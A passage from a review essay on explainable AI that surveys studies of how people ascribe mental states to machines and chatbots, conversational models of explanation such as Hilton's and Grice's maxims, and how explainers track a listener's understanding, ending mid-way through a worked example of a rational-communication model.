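Even the answers to the first question, which asked only for a description, referred to the car's purposes in 138 of 361 cases (38%). This figure is approximate because the researchers counted phrases such as "in order to" and "need to". Another 382 people rated the answers to the last three questions. Of the features they rated, how much an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions best predicted its quality, though the correlation with satisfaction was modest, at 0.31.

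Answers to the fourth question got slightly lower ratings than answers to the second and third. This is surprising, because people in earlier studies of simple algorithms preferred counterfactual explanations, such as "if she had drunk less, she would have been under the limit". Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the usual counterfactual, such as "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped", does not explain the purpose of an action because it changes the cause. Changing the action instead, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them", shows that the car stopped to avoid hitting the pedestrians.

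Whether the writers thought they were explaining a self-driving car made no detectable difference to the ratings or to how purposeful their explanations seemed. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have "no qualms" about ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to autonomous vehicles, but their results support a weaker conclusion. They had told all the writers the car's goal, which must have encouraged talk of goals. The rating questions called the car self-driving, so the experiment didn't test how people rate explanations of a human driver. Their definition of a purposeful explanation also includes functions, so "It stopped to let people cross" counts as purposeful even though it may only mean that engineers built the car to do so.

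In an online study by Stange and Kopp, 97 people watched videos of six robot behaviours that others had found surprising. The robot's spoken explanations made every behaviour easier to understand except the one that people already understood best. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours seem more desirable. Merely stating the action helped about as much as giving a reason for it, while combining the two in a causal explanation helped more, so reasons alone can't account for the whole benefit. The improved impression of the robot fits Malle's view that people explain behaviour partly to manage what others think of it.

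### What people ascribe to chatbots

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to rate how capable they thought ChatGPT was of various mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. When asked separately whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, 57% of people chose a number above the minimum, but the median was only 6.

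Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar split among 529 people. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of all these groups except robots. Both studies suggest that people readily grant a chatbot the mental states that explain clever answers but mostly deny it feelings, so they don't simply treat it as a person.

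These ratings can change depending on how others describe the technology. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) used Dennett's stances to make three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines (the physical stance), tools (the design stance) or companions (the intentional stance). They randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of the videos or none, then asked them to rate 40 mental capacities from 1 to 7.

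| Capacities | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings even for capacities it hadn't mentioned. The machine and tool videos had no such effect, perhaps because most people already thought of language models in roughly those ways. A study of 604 people nine months later found the companion video's effect again. But Stone found no effect from varying whether a news story used human-like or computational metaphors, so a few words may matter less than a sustained presentation.

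Age and experience may also affect how readily people ascribe mental states to AI. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, studied 1,530 US adults using a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "The system". The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, anthropomorphised it less than older people did. Yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which people who used ChatGPT more often ascribed more experience to it. The two findings are compatible, but they make it hard to predict whether people will stop ascribing mental states to the technology as they get used to it.

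### What people read into an explanation

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people interpret the output of XAI methods with the same concepts they use for behaviour. An explanation can therefore convey something its maker never intended. They adapt Malle's scheme and illustrate it with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. It was driving at 50 when it hit a bump it couldn't detect, which threw it off the road. They divide the explanation into four parts:

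- The internal representation is how the software represented the world, here as a road with a limit of 50. It takes the place of a person's belief.
- The representation causes are whatever produced that representation, namely the sign, the camera and the debris.
- The external cause is the bump, which contributed to the crash without affecting how the software represented anything.
- The contrast case is the foil, such as the same journey ending safely with a clean camera.

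When an explanation leaves one of these parts out, people may fill the gap by imagining what they would have thought in the system's place. Jacovi and colleagues examined several common types of XAI method and found that each left out at least one part.

One of their examples is a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive, and a feature-attribution method highlights "Mexican". The maker of the method means that changing this word would strongly affect the result. But the highlight doesn't show how the program represented the word or which change would matter, so a reader has to supply both. She could do so in at least two ways:

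1. The program treated "Mexican" as a nationality, and the contrast is with "Best Indian I've ever had!"
2. The program treated it as a type of food, and the contrast is with "Best fish I've ever had!"

Suppose she owns an Indian restaurant and chooses the first interpretation. She may conclude that the program is biased against Indian food, although nobody has told her so. The highlight would be accurate even if she were wrong. She can check by entering the sentence with "Indian" in it. If the label is still positive, she has to revise her theory.

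Other methods leave out the representation causes instead. A method that detects concepts inside a model might report that the model registered "whiskers" in a photograph of a cat. A person who sees the cat's whiskers will naturally think they were the cause, but the model may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. It could then also register whiskers in a photograph of grass and an animal that has none. A written explanation such as "because it has whiskers" leaves out the same causes. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which even computer-science students trained in AI ascribed human-like thought to AI systems on the basis of explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language.

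The analysis is conceptual. Jacovi and colleagues imagined what an explainee might infer but didn't measure how often people make these mistakes. They also concede that many neural networks have no symbolic internal representations, so there may be no clear answer to what "Mexican" meant in the program.

Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the explainee a mental model that later behaviour doesn't contradict. They consider faithfulness useful for this but not necessary. This standard is also open to question, because the restaurant owner's theory of bias could meet it if she never tried a second sentence. They reply that people must search for contradictions for long enough, but they don't say how long.

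### When talk of beliefs and goals helps

Explaining a machine by its goals lets people predict a lot about it from little information. A passenger who knows that a self-driving car is heading for the station can predict that it will find another route if a road is closed. A list of the sensor readings behind its last turn wouldn't tell her this. Gyevnar and colleagues make the same point about people, who will take another road home if their usual one is closed because they still intend to get there. Thellman and de Graaf add that people already know the language of beliefs and desires, whereas a decision tree is useful mainly to engineers.

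However, none of these experiments tested whether such explanations helped people predict what a machine would do. Gyevnar and colleagues asked people whether an explanation was satisfying and whether it let them judge when to trust the car. Chromik and colleagues' loan study showed how far people's sense of understanding can exceed their ability to predict. The claim that these explanations improve prediction therefore rests mostly on argument and on everyday success with machines such as chess computers.

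Explaining a machine by its beliefs can also mislead people, because they expect anything that has beliefs to have a person's other mental abilities too. A human driver who misread the sign might still have doubted that anyone would allow 50 km/h on such a narrow street, but the car's software may have had no way to doubt it. Language models can mislead people in the same way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they match humans on static tests of reasoning about what others believe, but the links between their representations of beliefs and their planning are brittle. A user who sees a chatbot pass such a test may wrongly expect it to consider people's beliefs when it plans something for her.

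Thellman and de Graaf give an example of people expecting too much of a robot. They showed 155 people a video in which someone distracts a Pepper robot and moves a ball from under one cup to another, and 19% of them explained the robot's behaviour by its belief that the human was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots generally act on beliefs about things, not about other minds. The people who ascribed this belief to Pepper were less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a negotiation task.

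Misplaced trust is a similar risk, though not every mental state ascribed to a machine increases trust. Colombatto and colleagues asked people which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's. These answers actually came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. When the two disagreed, people switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took the advice more often, even though it was no more accurate than their own answers. Those who ascribed more experience to ChatGPT took the advice slightly less often. Chen and colleagues likewise found that people trusted language models more after watching the tool video than after the companion video. In their follow-up study, the machine video made people less likely to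 rely on self-contradictory answers.

Blame can go astray too. "The car thought the limit was 50" is a good explanation of its speed, but it makes the car sound like the culprit. Mentioning the debris raises the question of who should have cleaned the camera, or why the software didn't detect that something was covering it. Malle's distinction is useful here. The car was following its rules when it drove at 50, so something like a reason explains that. Nobody intended the crash, which calls for causes. Talk of goals and beliefs works best for a system that is doing what its designers built it to do, and the people investigating a failure usually need to know about the mechanism as well. (Whether the reasons a system gives for itself are faithful is a separate problem.)

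### Useful talk and real minds

A chess player can predict a computer's moves by treating it as if it wants to win, without thinking it has wishes. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that, in Dennett's framework, people can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking those beliefs really exist. Two people who ascribe the same beliefs and desires to a robot should make the same predictions, even if only one of them thinks it has a mind.

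We can't tell what people think a machine is from the words they use to explain it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found people ascribing beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them. Datteri notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have set out to ask people whether they think robots have minds. Colombatto and colleagues came closer by asking about consciousness, but the answers are evidence of people's opinions, not of whether ChatGPT is conscious.

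What people really believe about a machine's mind can still affect how they behave. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* treats it as scientifically open whether ascriptions of mental states to AI are well grounded, and warns that false ones could lead people to misplace their trust in AI companions or neglect other people for them. A passenger who says that the car "wants" to turn left loses nothing if it has no wants, as long as it turns left. But someone who stays up late because she thinks her chatbot would be lonely without her loses sleep needlessly if she is wrong.

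## Explanation as conversation

A bank's analyst can work out alone why the credit-scoring system turned down an application, but to explain the rejection she needs a listener, and what she should say depends on what that person asked and already knows. In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton presented a conversational model based on this difference between finding a cause and explaining it to someone, and he developed the model further in the following years.

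### Finding a cause and answering a question

In *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, Hilton (1991) divides explanation into two stages. The first is hypothesis generation, in which a person looks for the most likely account of an event. The second is explanation tuning, in which the person uses that account to answer a particular question.

He illustrates this with newspaper reports on the *Challenger* disaster. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, which let hot gas burn through. A good answer includes the seals if someone asks what was wrong with the shuttle's design, and the cold if they ask why the launch should not have gone ahead that day. Both answers come from the same account and are equally likely to be true.

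Hilton also tested his distinction between doubting a cause (discounting) and merely leaving it unsaid. In one story, a factory worker with lung cancer blames the factory, where the cancer rate is nine times that of comparable industries. When people learnt that he smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease, they rated his explanation as less true, less informative and less relevant. In another story, a watch breaks when a hammer hits it. When people learnt that this was a routine factory test, they rated the hammer explanation as just as true, but less informative and less relevant, much like the oxygen in the *Challenger* example. Similarly, a feature that pushes every applicant's score in the same direction may have a large effect on the score but still be a poor answer to an applicant who asks "Why me?"

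People also adapt their explanations to what the listener knows. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to pick an abnormal factor they thought the listener didn't know about. *Attribution in conversational context* adds that people who generally adjust their behaviour to their company were no more likely than others to do this and, if anything, did it less.

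### Grice's maxims and a rejected loan

Hilton argued that good explanations follow the rules for cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975. Grice thought people expect each other to contribute what the conversation needs at that point, and he divided this principle into four maxims.

Suppose the bank's system rejected an applicant mainly because she has had credit for only 14 months. "You have had credit for only 14 months" would satisfy all four maxims. The bank could break each of them as follows:

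- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for. If the bank blames her income because that sounds more reasonable, she may spend a year trying to earn more before she applies again.
- **Quantity:** say as much as the listener needs and no more. "You did not meet our criteria" leaves her guessing. A list of 40 factors also breaks the maxim, because she can't tell that 39 of them hardly mattered.
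- **Relation:** be relevant. If the letter mentions that she rents her flat, she will probably think that renting counted against her, even if the bank only copied this from her form.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. "You have a thin file" is lenders' jargon for a short credit history, but she may think that she forgot to send some documents.

The remark about renting is true, but it misleads her. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without saying it. His theory explains how people do this on purpose, as when someone who is asked about a meal replies that it was "certainly healthy", but the implicature in the bank's letter is accidental.

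Irrelevant facts can also weaken the influence of relevant ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. People who also read irrelevant facts about him predicted higher grades at 3 hours and lower grades at 31 than people who read only the hours. Miller warns that showing a full chain of causes could similarly dilute the ones that answer the question.

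The maxims can conflict. "Something about the booster rocket" was too vague to be a useful explanation of the *Challenger* disaster, but Hilton points out that each more precise version was more likely to be wrong. Similarly, a bank that says "something in your credit record" is less likely to be wrong than one that names a specific entry, but its explanation is less useful.

Listeners take the speaker's motives into account too. Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident that contained false assumptions. People later remembered these as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Miller expects people who distrust an AI system to be just as sceptical of its explanations. The opposite risk seems at least as serious, because people who see a machine as neutral could accept false assumptions from it that they would have questioned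 from a bank manager.

Miller argues that the maxims apply to charts as well as sentences, because a person can ask a question by clicking on something and get a picture in reply. But the maxims may not apply equally in every culture. The University of Western Australia's *The unspoken rule of conversation that explains why AI chatbots feel so human* presents them as principles of conversation in Western cultures "at least".

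### Common ground

To say neither too much nor too little, an explainer has to know what the listener already knows. Common ground is what both people take to be shared, including their history with each other (Fox Tree and Clark, 2013). It grows during a conversation because once both people accept that the listener has understood something, that understanding becomes shared and the speaker can build on it (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992). After a clerk and an applicant have sorted out what "credit history" covers, neither has to define it again.

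Psychologists call this work grounding. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, describe it as reaching a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. They give the example of Alan, who asks Beth whether she was there "when they erected the new signs". He needs her to do four things:

1. notice that he is speaking
2. identify his words
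3. understand what he means by them
4. consider answering

Beth gets stuck on the third and asks which signs. Alan says he means the little notice boards that showed people where to go, and she answers "no". From her answer, he can tell that she noticed, heard and understood the question. The bank that sends a rejection letter gets no such evidence and doesn't even know whether the applicant opened the envelope.

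"Well enough for current purposes" is a modest standard, and it varies with the purpose. Someone deciding whether to apply to another bank needs to understand less than someone preparing an appeal. Both people in a conversation help to meet the standard. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue that participants share responsibility for the understanding of each utterance, so Beth would have let Alan down if she had guessed which signs he meant and said nothing.

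Halpern and Pearl formalised part of this idea. Their model represents what the explainee knows as the set of situations she considers possible, and an explanation as information that rules some of them out until she can identify the cause. Suppose the applicant knows that her income was sufficient and thinks the reason was either a short credit history or a missed payment. Telling her that the bank has no record of a missed payment leaves only the short credit history. Telling her that her income was sufficient would also be true, but it would rule out nothing because she already knows it.

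It is less clear how people keep track of common ground. Horton and Gerrig, in *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, argue that much of the tailoring of speech to a listener comes from ordinary memory, without any special representation of the listener. On this view, seeing a person may remind a speaker of what the two have discussed. If so, a program might do some of the same tailoring by retrieving its earlier exchanges with a user.

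### Building Lego models with and without feedback

Clark and Krych tested how much people depend on evidence that the other person has understood. They paired 76 Stanford students who didn't know each other. One student in each pair, the director, had a finished model made of six to eight large Lego blocks. The other, the builder, couldn't see the model and had to copy it from loose blocks by following the director's instructions. Each pair did this for ten models, none of which resembled a familiar object.

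Twenty-eight pairs worked at the same table and could talk freely. For half of them, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. Another ten directors taped their instructions for builders who came in later. These builders could pause and rewind the tape as often as they liked, and did so an average of 7.7 times per model.

| | Talking, blocks hidden | Taped instructions |
|---|---|---|
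| Models with an error | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks with an error | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Average building time per model | 183 seconds | 245 seconds |

Pairs who could not monitor each other at all got about eight times as many models wrong as pairs who could. The most accurate of them did only as well as the least accurate pair who could talk. The instructions seem to have been the main problem. When Clark and Krych gave the worst taped instructions to a second builder, he got nine of the ten models wrong, compared with all ten for the first builder.

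Pairs worked faster when the director could see the blocks, but they were hardly more accurate. They took 90 seconds per model, compared with 194 seconds when a barrier hid the blocks, and used fewer than half as many words. (The 183 seconds in the table come from a separate comparison.) They made errors on 5 of 140 models with the blocks in view and 7 of 140 with the blocks hidden. Whether they could see each other's faces made no measurable difference. Talking was therefore enough to prevent most errors, and a shared view mainly saved people from checking everything aloud.

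The experiment is strong evidence against relying on one-way instructions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. The taped builders could not ask questions, and their directors could not respond to any confusion, so the lack of questions may have caused many of the errors. It is also easier to check whether someone has copied a model correctly than whether they understand why something happened. Clark and Krych note that novelists and reporters seem to make themselves understood without immediate feedback, probably because they have learnt to write and revise for readers they can't see. A carefully edited explanation might do better than an improvised tape.

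### Rules for an explanatory dialogue

If explanation is a conversation, a designer needs to know which moves each party can make. The philosopher Douglas Walton studied this for years, treating dialogue as a kind of game with rules. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) begins with the problem that someone who asks "why?" may want either an explanation, which helps them understand a claim that both people accept, or an argument, which tries to convince them of a claim they don't yet accept.

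Their rules follow from this. A player can request an explanation only of something both players accept. The other player must then explain it or admit that they can't, and the player who asked must say whether they understood. A player can argue only for a claim that the other doesn't accept.

"Why did the system turn me down?" is a request for an explanation, because nobody disputes that the system rejected the applicant. "Why does a short credit history count against me?" is ambiguous. The applicant may want to know how the system uses her history, or she may doubt that using it is fair. If she doubts the fairness, even an accurate description of the scoring formula doesn't answer her question. Bex and Walton would have the system ask her which she meant.

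Knowing when to stop explaining is also difficult. Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, divides the conversation into an opening, an explanation stage and a closing. An explanation succeeds if it transfers understanding, and an examination dialogue tests whether it has. Miller connects this test to the philosopher Michael Scriven's point that people prove they understand something by answering new questions about it rather than repeating what they heard. Walton also allows the parties to stop for practical reasons, since someone could otherwise keep asking for explanations forever.

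Walton's models are idealised. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead started from 398 recorded explanation dialogues, which included press interviews, supreme court hearings, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each part of the transcripts by hand, for example as a "why" question or a counter-argument, and worked out which parts followed which. In simplified form, their protocol runs like this:

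1. The explainee asks a question, or the explainer volunteers an explanation.
2. If there was a question, the explainer answers it or asks what it meant.
3. The explainee acknowledges the explanation, asks a follow-up question or disputes what the explainer said.
4. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation. Once they have dealt with it, they return to the explanation or finish.

They then tried the protocol on 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game about building railway routes. An agent tracked the opponent's eye movements to predict their next route, and the player could discuss these predictions with it in a chat window. In one exchange, the agent predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston because the opponent kept looking at it. The player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed, citing the opponent's latest glances. Of the 101 dialogues,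 96 fitted the protocol. The other five did not, because people made moves in parallel that the protocol treats as sequential.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because a hidden person wrote the agent's messages, followed the protocol, and had instructions to end the dialogue if a player made an invalid move. The study shows that people can comfortably talk within these rules, but it can't show how often they would have strayed from them with a less constrained partner.

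The protocol also has no examination stage. Madumal and colleagues treat the explainee's acknowledgement as the sign of understanding, which fits how people talk. But after seeing how far Chromik and colleagues' participants overrated their grasp of a loan model, we shouldn't put much weight on "OK, I see". (Later experiments on conversational systems measure understanding more directly.)

### Five tasks and the roles people bring to them

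The linguist Miriam Morek, who compared how children explain things at home and at school, described an explanation as a series of five tasks. Lohmer, in *How to End an Explanation*, treats four of them as negotiations between the parties and the third as the core of the explanation. In a conversation about the loan, they might look like this:

1. **Establishing relevance:** the applicant and the clerk agree that the rejection needs explaining.
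2. **Settling the explanandum:** they work out what puzzles her. It may be the rejection itself, or why her brother got a loan on a lower salary.
3. **Setting out relations:** the clerk describes how the short credit history led to the rejection.
4. **Closing:** they agree that the explanation is finished. In an example that Lohmer analyses, the explainee gives the first sign of this.
5. **Moving on:** they turn to something else, such as when she could apply again.

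A chart of feature scores can help only with the third task, because its designer has already decided what needs explaining and nobody finds out whether the explanation is finished. Miller's account of the social process is about passing on knowledge, so it also concentrates on the third task.

People have taken part in many explanations and know roughly how one goes, so they don't have to invent these steps each time. For this reason, the researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld call explaining a social practice, an established but flexible pattern of joint action. The practice assigns roles before anyone speaks. The explainer is supposed to know more, and the explainee is supposed to show at some point that she has understood. Tutors ask questions that students have to answer. In court, judges can interrupt a lawyer who is explaining something to them.

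Status and setting affect what people feel able to say. An applicant who would interrupt a friend when confused might nod at a bank manager, particularly if there is a queue behind her. The manager will then take her nod to mean she understood and continue from a point she never grasped.

Explainers can also use their wording to show whether they agree with a reason. Malle points out that a speaker who gives a reason without mentioning the mental state behind it seems to agree with it, while one who mentions the mental state leaves open whether they agree. A clerk who tells an applicant "The system thinks your credit history is too short" can distance himself from the decision, while "Your credit history is too short" makes it sound as if he agrees. The reason is the same, but the applicant might argue with a clerk who seems to agree with it and give up with one who distances himself.

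People can change these expectations as they talk. For example, a patient who turns out to be a nurse may soon be explaining part of her own case to the doctor. A system that assigns fixed roles of explainer and listener would not account for this change.

### Do people follow these rules with machines?

Almost all of this research is about people talking to people, and people may behave differently with a machine. Grice's theory gives a reason to expect this, because it holds that a speaker who implies something must believe it and expect the listener to recognise that belief. If a program has no beliefs, it can't strictly imply anything, and a sensible user might take its words at face value.

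Some of the evidence supports this. Gilbert remarked that people hardly ever seemed to ask computers for explanations. In Madumal and colleagues' transcripts, people argued in most kinds of conversation with other people but almost never with chatbots. Howley and colleagues found that students asked a robot more questions than they asked a human teacher, perhaps because they felt less pressure to look clever.

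Tetlock and colleagues provide the most telling result, although their experiment involved no machine. They repeated the study about David but told some people that a random procedure had picked the facts about him, and for those people the dilution effect disappeared. Irrelevant facts had apparently influenced people only because they assumed that someone had chosen those facts for a reason. An applicant who knows that software prints every field on her form might likewise ignore the remark about her flat.

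The *Ticket to Ride* players, however, thought they were chatting with a program, and they still asked follow-up questions and contradicted it. The older transcripts may lack arguments because chatbots at the time couldn't defend their answers, and people rarely argue for long with a program that can't. Current chatbots can, and according to the University of Western Australia's article, they also tend to give relevant and clear answers, though sometimes too long. Users therefore get regular practice in treating a machine's words as chosen for them. De Graaf and Malle also found that people explain robots with the same concepts they use for each other, so it is plausible that they would expect familiar kinds of answers.

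The evidence fits the idea that people drop some conversational habits with machines and keep others. They may worry less about looking ignorant but still assume that what a chatbot tells them is relevant, though none of these studies tested that combination directly. A designer would still be wise to follow the maxims, because an applicant who expects the software's answer to be relevant could spend years saving for a flat that would make no difference to her score. A short, relevant answer also does little harm to applicants who expect nothing of the software.

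## How explainers track and adjust to understanding

A bank clerk explaining a refused loan has to work out why it was refused and then put the reason into words for the applicant. He usually does both more than once, because her reply gives him something new to reason about, and he uses his conclusion to choose what to say next. Rohlfing and colleagues described this loop and gave it a notation when they objected to Miller's account of explanation as a one-way transfer of knowledge.

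### The gap between the goal and the estimate

The notation shortens explainee to EE and explainer to ER, and t stands for a moment in the conversation:

- C_EE[t] is the explainee's understanding of the explanandum at that moment.
- M_ER(C_EE[t]) is the explainer's estimate of that understanding. The explainer can't observe the understanding directly and has to infer it from questions, nods, hesitations and mistakes.
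- G_ER[t] is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand.
- Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t])) is the difference between the goal and the estimate, and it drives the explainer's next move.

The goal is written with a t because it can change during the conversation. It also usually covers less than the explainer knows. For example, a clerk who has learnt the bank's whole lending policy needn't teach it to every applicant.

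Both the goal and the estimate are in the explainer's mind. If the clerk wrongly thinks the applicant has understood, his estimate matches his goal and he stops explaining, however confused she is.

Explainers keep a partner model, a running picture of what the explainee knows, wants and has understood. Computer scientists have built partner models since at least 1980, when Weiner's BLAH had one. But Rohlfing and colleagues complain that much recent work in explainable AI (XAI) uses them only to personalise explanations to someone's recorded expertise or personality. A profile that lists someone as a novice doesn't change when they understand a point or get confused.

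To keep the estimate up to date, the explainer has to monitor the other person for signs of whether they have understood. Clark and Krych's directors did this when they watched their partners place the Lego blocks. Rohlfing and colleagues add that explainers also predict what someone who had understood would do next, and compare this with what the person does. If the clerk expects the applicant to ask when she can reapply, and she offers to fetch her payslips instead, she probably hasn't understood him.

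Scaffolding is temporary help fitted to what the other person can nearly do alone. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976 for the way an adult helps a child with a task "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". The adult handles the parts that are too hard, so the child can concentrate on the rest, and gives less help as the child improves. The adult has to know how the task breaks down and notice how the child is getting on. Pitsch and colleagues, for instance, found that parents demonstrating an action made larger movements when their children's attention drifted.

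Rohlfing and colleagues apply the idea to explanation in both directions, since an explainee can also supply something the explainer lacks. They use the term co-construction for the way both people jointly shape what they explain and how. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, similarly describes explaining as "tuning", in which each person has a mental model of the other's mental model. It notes that some early explanation and tutoring systems were designed on the assumption that only the human had to change.

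### A refused loan in three turns

Suppose the bank refused the applicant because she has had credit for only 14 months. A conversation about this might go as follows:

| Turn | What the applicant does | What the clerk thinks she understands | What he wants her to understand | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks why the bank refused her | The outcome, but not its cause | That her credit history is too short | Tells her that she has had credit for only 14 months |
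| 2 | Objects that she has paid her phone bill for ten years | That length matters, but not which payments count | What this bank counts as credit | Says that only borrowing counts, and asks her to go through her accounts |
| 3 | Concludes that only her credit card counts, and asks whether a second card would help | Why her history is short | What would change the decision | Explains that time would help but a new card would not |

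The subject of the explanation changes twice, from the refusal to the meaning of "credit history", and then to her next application. The clerk could not have prepared the answers as a list, because the applicant's question about a second card makes sense only once she knows what counts as credit.

Her remark about the phone bill is the most useful thing anyone says, because the clerk learns from it what she had misunderstood, which he might never have guessed. He then gives her the rule and leaves her to sort her own accounts, which she can do more easily than he can. He can also check from her answer that she has grasped the rule.

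If she had simply nodded after the first turn, he would have thought he had achieved his goal, and she would have gone home believing that the bank had lost track of ten years of phone bills. An explanation in a rejection letter always ends after that first turn.

The notation names the quantities in this conversation but doesn't include a way to calculate them. Rohlfing and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with how an explainer recognises understanding and when to change the goal. Subtracting an estimate from a goal requires a common way to represent both, and the framework doesn't provide one. The notation also omits the roles and expectations that people bring to explanation as a social practice, although the framework as a whole covers them.

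### Are people any good at this?

Adjusting an explanation depends on the explainer's estimate of what the listener understands, and there is good evidence that people estimate this badly. In a 2004 study of biology tutoring, Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong found that tutors could judge fairly well how much of the correct account their students knew, but were very bad at recognising their students' mistaken beliefs.

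Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors’ Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*, repeated this in Germany with 22 pairs, each made up of a university biology student as tutor and a pupil aged about 12 or 13. Each pair discussed a 59-sentence text about blood circulation, one sentence at a time. The pupils then took a 25-question test and drew the path of the blood through the body, and the tutors tried to predict the results.

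| | Pupils' actual results | Tutors' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts understood correctly | 49% | 58% |
| Concepts misunderstood | 43% | 26% |
| Pupils with a correct picture of the circulation | 36% | 82% |

The tutors predicted a pupil's exact answer to only 43% of the questions, even though they had sat with one child and talked about every sentence. A bank clerk has far less contact with an applicant.

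Explainers can't reliably find out whether people have understood by asking them. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates on research methods. Students' replies to questions such as "Do you understand?" were very misleading. The best evidence of understanding was how well students answered questions about the material, while the quality of the questions they asked was only a marginal sign. Explainers therefore may not be able to rely on people to reveal their confusion by asking about it.

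In *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2006) found that tutors do better when someone else estimates the learner's knowledge for them, which suggests that tailoring explanations is worthwhile. Advanced psychology students tutored first-year students over text chat, explaining depression and phobias when asked. In 15 of the 30 pairs, the tutor's screen also rated the first-year student's knowledge of clinical psychology, the theory in question and two of its concepts as low, moderate or high. The ratings came from a test the student had just taken.

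Both groups of students learnt the concepts about equally well. But those whose tutors could see the ratings were better at applying the concepts to new cases, such as how a woman came to fear flying, and showed fewer false beliefs. They also asked fewer follow-up questions, once the researchers had excluded one unusually inquisitive student from each group. So even a rough estimate with only three levels is useful, and an explainer who can't form one by watching could give a short test instead, which software can do easily. However, the experiment was small and its tutors had no tutoring experience, so experienced teachers might have gained less.

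Herppich and colleagues found that pupils ended up with a better picture of the circulation when their tutors had predicted their answers more accurately (a correlation of 0.59). This is further evidence that accurate tutors may teach better, but it is weaker than it looks because the tutors generally expected too many right answers. Their predictions would therefore have been more accurate for pupils who knew more, whatever the reason.

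Some of the benefit of tutoring may not depend on the tutor accurately estimating what the student understands. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues found that students learnt just as well when their tutors could only prompt them and not explain. Perhaps the students gained mainly by working things out, much like the eighth-graders who explained a text to themselves. If so, an explainer who isn't sure what someone has understood would do well to ask her to try the next step herself. She may learn from trying, and her answer is better evidence of her understanding than a nod.

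### Explanation as rational communication

In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the loop in which explainers track and adjust to a listener's understanding. They built on the Rational Speech Acts framework, which expresses Grice's idea of cooperative conversation mathematically by assuming that speakers consider how a listener will interpret their words.

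In their account, Bob asks Alice "why?" because something happened that he thought improbable. Alice then does two things:

1. She infers what Bob believes. She starts from a guess and updates it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Her evidence includes the events he didn't ask about, since he presumably expected those.
2. She chooses what to say. Each possible remark has a value, and the higher its value, the more likely she is to make it.

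Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy in Explanation*, write the choice in a short form:

Pr(u) ∝ exp(β · V(u))

Here u is a remark and V(u) is its value to the explainer. The number β determines how reliably she picks the best remark. At zero she chooses at random, and at a very high value she always chooses the best. V(u) is the sum of an understanding term, which measures how probable the event would seem to the listener after hearing the remark, and a social term, which covers considerations such as not insulting him. Chandra and colleagues' original formula separately subtracts a penalty for length and another for telling Bob what he already knows, which they compare to "mansplaining".

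To see how this works, take a bank that refuses applicants only if they have both a low income and many credit cards. An applicant knows this rule and knows that her income counts as low, but she doesn't realise that her six cards count as many. Suppose she would give a refusal a 5% chance on her income alone and an 80% chance if she knew about both. Let each fact the clerk mentions cost 0.10 in length, and let a fact she already knows cost another 0.10. With β at 5, his choices come out as follows:

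| What the clerk mentions | Chance she now gives the refusal | Cost of length | Cost of repetition | V | Probability that he says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
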